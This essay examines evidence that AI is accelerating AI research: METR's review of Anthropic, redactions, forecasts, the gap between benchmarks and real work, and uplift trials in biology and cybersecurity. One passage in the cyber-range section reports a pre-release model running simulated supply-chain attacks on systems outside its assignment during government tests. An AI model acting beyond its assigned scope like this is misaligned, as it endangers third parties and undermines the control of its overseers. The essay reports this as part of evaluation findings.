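METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, though it calls this very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. That fits Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April, which credited human research for the gains the company could identify.

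Anthropic's staff disagree about how much AI contributes to faster research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, but now try many more ideas with AI. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Most of the help comes from AI assisting people, although METR saw some signs that AI working alone will soon play a larger role.

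The employees' estimate that the best internal model made them 12 times more productive comes from emoji polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The figure was about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In May, it had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and because it is difficult to get people to judge their own speed-up accurately (METR, 2026).

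Even an accurate 12 would be compatible with an overall rate of 1.9. Economists often describe output that needs both labour and equipment with a formula like this:

research speed = labour^a × computing^(1 − a)

Here *a* sets how much labour matters. If computing stays the same and labour becomes 12 times as productive, research goes 1.9 times as fast when *a* is about 0.26. If *a* is 0.5, labour needs to be only 3.6 times as productive for the same speedup, which would make the employees' estimate far too high. The polls can't show which value of *a* is right.

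Counts of code have similar problems. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), who led METR's original time-horizon study, used the eightfold figure to estimate the effect on research, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. He found that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output under every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with him. His estimate depends heavily on the assumption about quality, and AI often writes long-winded code.

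METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months. It found no evidence of significant limits from algorithms, data, or the computing power needed for training and experiments. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it isn't confident in this finding.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, this included the analysis of bottlenecks.

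That loss matters more than any missing detail about the 1.9, because bottlenecks determine whether the acceleration the benchmark measured over the past year will continue. In the growth model, they would raise *d* or lower *s*. Readers have to trust METR's statement that it found none, and METR says the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled much, because METR says that a lot of it has several plausible interpretations. But other experts could have proposed interpretations of their own. An economist who suspects that METR has confused the effect of AI with the effect of hiring can't check this without seeing the evidence.

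Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

His second reason is serious, because if Anthropic has found a way to double its pace, publishing it could let everyone else do the same. That is a reason to keep the evidence from rivals, but a government agency could read it in confidence. Mowshowitz repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Trahan's planned requirement for audits of recursive self-improvement would be a more routine way to get the same information.

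### Reasons to doubt the figure

A company can speed up by spending more money. METR had Anthropic's headcount data and ruled out faster growth in training compute, but running AI agents also takes chips. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that when AI companies use their own models, they use about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary customers do. Some of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI may therefore come from spending a lot of money on running it.

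METR could still be right about the 80%, since AI would be doing the work whatever it cost. The objection matters more for forecasts. If each further gain costs much more than the last, the loop depends on revenue, which can't keep multiplying as it has in the past two years.

Anthropic might also have improved quickly because it started behind and could adopt methods its rivals had already worked out. That would explain the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, though METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Catching up is a poor explanation for the latest results, because by September Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and had fewer methods left to copy. The figure of 1.4 may also be too low for the industry as a whole, because METR's access at Anthropic did not cover other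 companies' unreleased models.

Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before, which METR lists among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. If Anthropic's normal pace was 30% faster than METR's baseline, the 1.9 becomes about 1.5. That would still be a considerable acceleration, but about half as large as it first appears. The unreleased models don't help with this problem, because they add nothing to the record of 2023 to 2025.

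The AECI also measures performance on tasks that a program or another model can grade. METR says this could exaggerate the improvement, although AECI growth has at times understated the growth in real-world effects. Progress on easily graded tasks may be enough to affect the feedback loop, because AI research includes such tasks as making code run faster and reducing a model's prediction error, though other parts of it, such as choosing which experiment to run, are harder to grade.

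Finally, METR depends on AI companies for access, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story, reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but does accept access and free use of models.

METR's conduct suggests that this pressure hasn't been decisive. In May, METR wrote that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, it wrote that the company's public August report understated the acceleration. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That makes it less likely that METR found a speed-up because it expected one. METR still can't rule out that the few things Anthropic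 withheld would have changed its findings, and only a legal right of access would fix that.

### What the companies measure themselves

Anthropic's public August report said AI had significantly sped up research but had not doubled its pace. The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

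| Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Anthropic's public report, August |
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from an indicator in the private version of that report |
| At least 1.5 | System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September, according to Mowshowitz |
| 1.7 | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| 1.9 | METR's main analysis of AECI scores, November |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same scores under other assumptions |
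| 1.4 | METR's analysis with all developers' models |

The August report was about how much AI speeds up research, while the AECI figures cover acceleration from any cause. Still, the figures are close enough that Anthropic and METR differ more in how they describe the evidence than in what they think is happening.

The description matters because Anthropic's safety policy imposes obligations when certain thresholds are crossed. In a second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the main assessment, saying the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

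A measure that can give any value from 1.1 to 2.9 is a poor trigger, because a company could honestly claim to be on either side of the threshold and has a commercial reason to choose the side with fewer obligations. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands relative to the policy.

Anthropic also measures the share of its research that AI does. In September it said Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

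The projected date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 100% around February 2028. An S-shaped curve through the same two points passes 90% in February 2027, then slows as only the hardest work remains. Neither curve accounts for whether the last few per cent are ordinary tasks or decisions that all the other work depends on.

OpenAI's figures suggest that its agents can't yet replace a researcher, though they can be very useful to one who checks their work. In October, the agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the rate in March. The Indian Express says the company aims to have an AI researcher that can make progress in deep learning and alignment by March 2028.

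### From METR's estimate to 2027

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario about AI quickly automating its own development, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. In August, Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected such AI soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

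They start from the estimate that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. METR's rate of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9, and they take 80% of that increase, about 0.7, to get 1.7. They calculate that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

They stress that it is also a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In the labour formula above, with *a* at 0.26 and computing unchanged, research would go 1.7 times as fast only if labour became nearly eight times as productive.

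They then used several methods to get a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running | July or September 2027 | Progress stays at its recent rate, with no further speed-up from automation |
| Extend employees' estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 | The self-reports are accurate and keep growing exponentially |
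| Extend Anthropic's data on automated tasks | Late 2027 | The recent trend in automation continues |
| Extend the rise in research speed per ECI point | December 2027, or July 2027 | For December, the self-reports are accurate; for July, AI gave no meaningful help a year ago |
| Tom Davidson's simple growth model | Sometime in 2027 | Better software alone can sustain the loop |
| The group's full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 | The model is right, and so is the 1.7 |

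All the dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Anthropic has already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. That delay alone would hardly change a forecast for late 2027, but the 60-to-90-day waits that Amodei wants the law to require would change it, especially if several model generations remained.

The six methods in the table share much of their evidence, so their apparent agreement is not independent confirmation. Two use the employees' estimates that METR considered very weak, and most depend on Anthropic's recent pace being real and lasting. If METR has misjudged the acceleration, several of these dates will be wrong together. If the acceleration were 1.3, the low figure that METR would not have found surprising, the same arithmetic would put AI's share of the speed-up at only about 1.2, which is within the range Greenblatt had expected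 for the year.

The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. The group's model simulates many possible futures, and the filter discards those in which AI isn't speeding up progress about as much as METR estimates. In August, even in Kokotajlo's version, less than 4% of simulated futures reached a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. These have the most extreme settings, so they go on to produce very fast progress. When an event happens despite such low odds under a model, the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues accept this and discuss what they might have got wrong, without reaching firm conclusions. Requiring that AI's effect was only 1.2 in May also pushes the date later, because it implies slower growth since then than most of the surviving simulations show.

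The simpler extrapolations are more persuasive because they need fewer assumptions. If recent progress in research taste continues, the first row gives a date in 2027 even without a runaway loop. But research taste is hard to measure, and METR found that models couldn't design useful new tests for AI, which is a bad sign for their research taste.

Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

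### The comparison with mathematics

Christiano thinks AI has already automated mathematics, and he expects AI research to follow. In mathematics, OpenAI's models abruptly began answering long-open questions once they reached a certain perplexity score. If machine learning follows the same course, a long period in which AI only assists researchers could end within a few model generations.

Mathematics and machine learning research both consist largely of technical reasoning that people can do at a computer, and both produce results that a computer can often score. Machine learning is easier in one respect, because small advances are useful, whereas half a proof may not be. For example, 35 changes that each make training 2% more efficient together double its efficiency.

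The main difference is how much computation it takes to check the AI's work. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 proofs in a formal language and only ten are correct. A proof-checking program can pick out the ten with little computation, so the AI can be useful even if it is wrong 99% of the time. Suppose instead that it proposes 1,000 ways to improve a model, and testing each one takes 100 chips for a day. The tests need 100,000 chip-days, or ten days on 10,000 chips, and those chips can't be used for anything else in the meantime.

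Results in AI research are also less final than mathematical proofs, because a training method that works on a small model can fail on a large one. Finding out may take a training run so expensive that a company can afford very few. AI's success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that it can learn to produce original technical work, but weaker evidence about how much that work will speed up development of the next model.

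Better judgement would reduce the difference. If an AI could tell in advance which 50 of the 1,000 ideas were worth testing, the tests would take half a day instead of ten days. This is why research taste matters so much in the AI Futures forecasts. But McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

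## Whether test results carry over to real work

Most forecasts of automated AI research start from tests with clear instructions and results that a program can score. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google also published figures on how their agents handle requests from their own researchers. Naam compared the two kinds of evidence in November and concluded that AI is much less capable at real work than the tests suggest.

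### Sixteen minutes and nine minutes

He uses the 80% time horizon, which METR's tests put at about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. He estimates the horizons of newer models from their ECI scores.

Naam then turns to the companies' own records of how often agents succeed on tasks of different lengths. At Google, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure is about 16 minutes, after Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' software tools. The benchmark-based estimates are much longer, at roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times its figure) and six hours for Google (41 times).

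He also argues that the gap is widening. From June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than in METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario.

This last claim matters most for a forecast to 2031. A constant gap only delays progress. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, real work will reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months. Naam himself notes that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. But if the gap keeps widening, forecasts based on benchmarks become less accurate the further ahead they go. Google published data for only one period, so only OpenAI's record can show whether the gap is widening.

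### What OpenAI measured

For its September post, OpenAI had an AI classifier estimate how long each task would have taken a person and judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention.

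The November update reports how often agents finished tasks on their own, with enough numbers to check roughly whether the gap is widening. The last two rows below apply METR's success curve to the first two, treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
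| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's benchmark trend, but the 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months. The curve flattened, which suggests that agents got much better at long tasks but still fail at many short ones.

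The 80% figures are much less certain, because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the calculation. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he adjusted the data, which this calculation doesn't do. Still, the gap seems to be widening mainly for work that has to be right at least 80% of the time. OpenAI's agents have roughly kept pace with the tests on work where failing half the time is acceptable.

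Agents' success also depends on the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives August to October success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents succeeded 72% of the time when answering technical questions but 29% when building environments to train and evaluate models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

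Humans still mostly decide what to work on. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

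An agent that often fails can still be very useful. In an OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. In another survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If a researcher can spot a failed attempt in a minute, failures waste little time. But TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

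Google is more cautious about the overall effect. The safety report on its newest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI is automating some parts of it. Some Google employees doubt that the model's test scores match its ability, especially in programming, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*.

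### How a gap could arise without slow progress

Part of the gap may come from how people measure task length. METR timed skilled people who were new to a project, and someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's 16 minutes is the time such an insider would take, it could be as much as 160 minutes on METR's scale, which would cut the gap from 33-fold to 3.3-fold. At a four-month doubling time, the remaining gap would be about seven months of progress.

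So faster experts could account for most of the gap but not all of it, and a fixed difference in speed can't explain why the gap would widen. It is also unclear whose speed is reflected in the human times that OpenAI's classifier estimated. Benchmarks don't offer a firm comparison either. METR (2026) wrote in July that most benchmarks for AI research either have no human baseline or have one only at 8 or 40 hours, and that their problems often don't reflect frontier research.

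People may also give agents harder work as the agents improve. At OpenAI, agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code to serve models. If these were the only two kinds of request, and monitoring fell from 60% of requests to 40%, the overall success rate would drop from 57% to 47% even though the agents were as good as before. Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove this effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

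The effect can also make agents look better than they are. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March might come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Its September post described notable growth in technical help and monitoring, two of the things agents do best, but also more delegation of long, high-level tasks, which would lower the success rate. Outsiders can't tell which change affected the rate more.

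Vague or impossible requests shorten the 80% horizon proportionally more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of requests are impossible as written, a model must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all requests. On METR's curve, that would cut a model's 80% horizon from 12 minutes to about two and a half, while its 50% horizon would fall from one hour to about 40 minutes. This is why Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figure. He says that uncertainty about the adjustment doesn't much change his conclusions.

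Finally, according to a summary in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified. This supports Naam, because customers need software that maintainers will accept. METR adds that the agents might have done better with the human feedback that programmers normally get before a final decision.

OpenAI's published totals show that faster experts can't be the whole explanation, but they aren't enough to distinguish real weakness in the agents from the effects of changing tasks, unclear requests and different marking. OpenAI could learn much more by running its March and October models on the same sample of requests and having the same people judge the results.

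METR's original study provides some evidence that the gap may stay constant. Todd points out that AI did worse on its messier tasks but improved on them at about the same rate as on the others. However, none of those tasks was as messy as original research, so the result may not apply to most of what OpenAI's staff do.

### From faster coding to finished software

A randomised trial avoids the problem of changing tasks, because chance decides which tasks people do with AI. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) describes one that METR ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large projects into pieces of an hour or two. They estimated how long each task would take, and METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for it.

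The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers thought it had made them 20% more productive. The slowdown didn't fade as they gained experience during the study, although developers who used AI as they normally would slowed down less than those who experimented with it.

The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and working with AI slowed them down on tasks of roughly an hour. Yet on METR's benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour, meaning it completed about half of the tasks that take people that long. Both results can be right, because the developers knew their projects well and worked quickly without help, while a tool that often fails takes time to instruct and check.

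The trial is weak evidence about current models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models do make developers faster, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure the effect reliably. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld some tasks, because they expected AI to speed up their work and didn't want to do it by hand. The study therefore missed some of the tasks where AI helps most. Many developers also now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measures their output.

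The developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant because the surveys at OpenAI and Anthropic also rely on people's impressions of how much AI helps them. AI's effect on developers' speed may have changed completely since 2025, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging it.

Faster coding doesn't necessarily lead to a matching increase in finished software either. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads showed no corresponding increase.

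The formula for partly automated work shows how this could happen. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and coding is 36% of the work behind a release, the whole process becomes 1.3 times as fast. The rest of the work might be deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fixing what users complain about. Downloads are a reasonable measure of whether a model's work reached anyone, but they also depend on how much software people want, which makes them a poor measure of what the model can do.

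Most American businesses don't use AI. The share that do rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau survey figures discussed in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026).

Those two figures come from the same survey question, but older figures come from a narrower one. Until late 2025 the bureau asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and about a tenth said yes. It now asks about AI in any business function, including office work such as marketing and accounting. A chart that joins the two series would show adoption nearly doubling, mainly because the question changed.

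The share of firms using AI rose by four percentage points in eight months, while time horizons may have quadrupled. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion. But it can't settle whether test results carry over to real tasks, because a firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has handed most of its programming to agents.

### Biology laboratories and computer networks

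Whether test results carry over also matters for dangerous abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says models have far surpassed PhD-level experts on some specialised knowledge in chemistry and biology. That doesn't establish that they can guide an untrained person through laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2025 and published the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The novices then attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled a way of producing a virus from its genetic material.

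Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent virologists. It can't rule out a moderate benefit, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Regulators who relied only on knowledge tests would have overestimated the danger in 2025, and they may underestimate it now if they rely only on this trial.

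Models have also improved on realistic cybersecurity tests. The AI Security Institute reported that their success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. Those tasks were separate exercises, so the institute also built cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker has to complete many steps in order.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company. With the same computing budget, GPT-4o from 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. In April the institute found that Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. The simulated company had no security staff trying to stop the attack, so a well-defended network would be harder to attack.

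Later models also attacked systems outside their assignment. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra did so in 29.2% of runs of one simulation, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were switched off for the test.

The difference between biology and hacking is partly that biology requires physical work. A novice with perfect instructions can still contaminate a cell culture, and may need days to try again. An agent attacking a network works entirely in software, so a good simulation contains most of what it would face in reality, and another attempt takes little time.

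The 80% horizon is also a poor measure of danger because attackers can easily repeat their attempts. An employer can't rely on an agent that fails 95% of the time, but an attacker could try it against 100 companies. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of breaking into at least one is over 99%. Real attempts are not fully independent, because companies that detect an attack can warn others. How quickly they do so may matter more than whether the agent could do a day's work for an employer.

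## What forecasters expect, and how well they have done

Forecasters have to weigh the benchmark trends and the speed-up in AI research against AI's weaker results in real work. Most try to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, loosely meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Their median dates range from 2027 to 2098, but the forecasters are often answering very different questions.

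### The newest dates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest AGI dates from its panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records of predicting world events. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises the survey results AI Impacts released in September. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make predictions and have them scored.

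*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) is the source of the AI Futures Project's dates in the table. It was published before the group's November forecasts, which give much earlier dates. The Decoder reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had estimated the probability that AI will build its own successor.

| Forecaster | Question | Respondents | When asked | Median |
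|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | When will most of the panel agree that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100? | AI experts | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| As above | As above | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | When will machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 1,580 researchers, with the next question | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | When could machines take over every occupation? | As above | December 2024 | 2098 |
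| Metaculus | When will "weakly general" AI arrive? | About 1,800 users | Standing in July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | When will the first general AI system arrive? | About 1,900 users | Standing in July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | When would a leading AI company rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI? | The three authors | August 2026 | November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 |
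| Jack Clark | When will AI build its successor with no human involvement? | One person | May 2026 | During 2028 (about 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028) |

The 2026 International AI Safety Report gives no date and treats a plateau, steady progress and rapid acceleration as plausible up to 2030. On rapid acceleration, Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot survey on whether six years of progress (2018 to 2024) could soon be compressed into two. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a sample of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, so one or two different participants could have changed either figure noticeably.

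### Why the dates differ by decades

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) counts a commercial system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. A system that outperforms 90% of lawyers, accountants and programmers but only half of all translators would not qualify. Metaculus requires a general AI system to pass a long conversation test and assemble a complicated model car with a robot, so its forecast date depends partly on progress in robotics.

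Researchers give very different answers when AGI is defined less strictly. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought it already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. The sample is small, but the result shows that a forecast date means little unless the definition is given with it.

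Forecasts can depend on a question's wording even when the definitions are close. AI Impacts got 2042 when it asked about automating every task and 2098 when it asked about automating every occupation, although occupations are made up of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes a similar gap in an earlier round to the time needed for economic deployment, but the survey asked when occupations could be automated, not when employers would automate them. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Respondents may find it harder to imagine a machine as a surgeon or a priest than to accept an abstract claim about tasks.

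Conditions also change what a median means. FRI's 2050 applies only if most of the panel comes to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Combining the two answers gives:

chance of AGI by 2050 = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, if it rises evenly between the panel's median of 2050 and its 75% point of 2065. This estimate is rough because the two medians may come from different people, but it shows that the usual reading of FRI's date is several years too early.

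AI Impacts published the answers to its latest survey 21 months after collecting them. In that time, the longest time horizon in METR's series rose from 40 minutes to at least 16 hours. Some respondents would surely answer differently now, though nobody knows by how much.

The survey results also depend on who replies. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and got a response rate of about 10%. Portfolio reports that staff at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts used to build its list. After the 2023 round, Korzekwa and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but people of the same age and field can still differ in how much they worry about AI, which could affect whether they reply. Of the latest respondents, 34% wanted faster AI development and 34% wanted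 slower, so they weren't uniformly alarmed.

### Two forecasts that could both come true

Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gives a median date of January 2029 for an automated coder, while FRI's experts give a median of 2050 for AGI. Both forecasts could come true because they are about different milestones.

Suppose that in January 2029 a leading company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than give up its coding AI. Halstead's forecast would then have come true, even if the same AI still struggled to negotiate for clients or run a school, where success takes years to judge. Suppose also that by 2040 AI outperforms nearly everyone in most office jobs, but doesn't do so in every occupation, as FRI's definition of AGI requires, until 2049. A year later, most of the panel agrees that AGI exists.

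Halstead's date also assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, while FRI's panel has to allow for delays from regulation, war or a pause. So someone who thinks AGI will be technically possible by 2035 could still give FRI a later date.

The main disagreement is about what happens after coding is automated. The AI Futures Project expects an automated coder to help produce AI that surpasses people in other fields fairly soon. Someone who doesn't expect AGI until 2050 must believe that either automating coding or the work remaining after it will take much longer. FRI's date doesn't show which of these its experts believe.

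Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, separates capability from use more clearly. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50% chance that it will actually be doing half of those jobs within ten years of gaining that ability. His AGI forecast is early, but he could still expect many people to have office jobs in the 2040s.

### Todd's scorecard

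In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, but only slightly. He suggests that what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

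Todd is on FRI's panel and scored his own forecasts as well. He predicted that the best model would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best model reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but AI had scored 53% by the end of 2025.

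The original forecasts support much of this, but not all. Todd writes that most people expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached it in April. In FRI's figures, the public forecast 3 hours, experts 3.4 and superforecasters 3.5. The April result was METR's measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which exceeded only the public's forecast. Newer models have probably passed the other two, judging by Naam's estimates from their benchmark scores.

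Todd also says that almost nobody predicted AI's progress in mathematics. His main evidence is the AI Impacts survey, in which the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians haven't finished checking the proof. FRI's panel was less far off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040, which was an easier target because help counted.

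Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is the strongest evidence against the "almost everyone" claim. It scored 421 people's forecasts of where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most of the participants were recruited through a newsletter and social media.

| What they predicted | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with OpenAI's o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
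| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

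They were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, which Todd underestimated even though he made his forecast later. Their biggest benchmark error was an underestimate, but they overestimated progress on SWE-bench. Flaws in that benchmark may explain part of the error. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those audited, or about 16% of the full set, had faulty tests.

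Most of these forecasters were also unusually bullish about AI, with half expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Todd's conclusion therefore holds better for FRI's panel than for people who already expected rapid progress.

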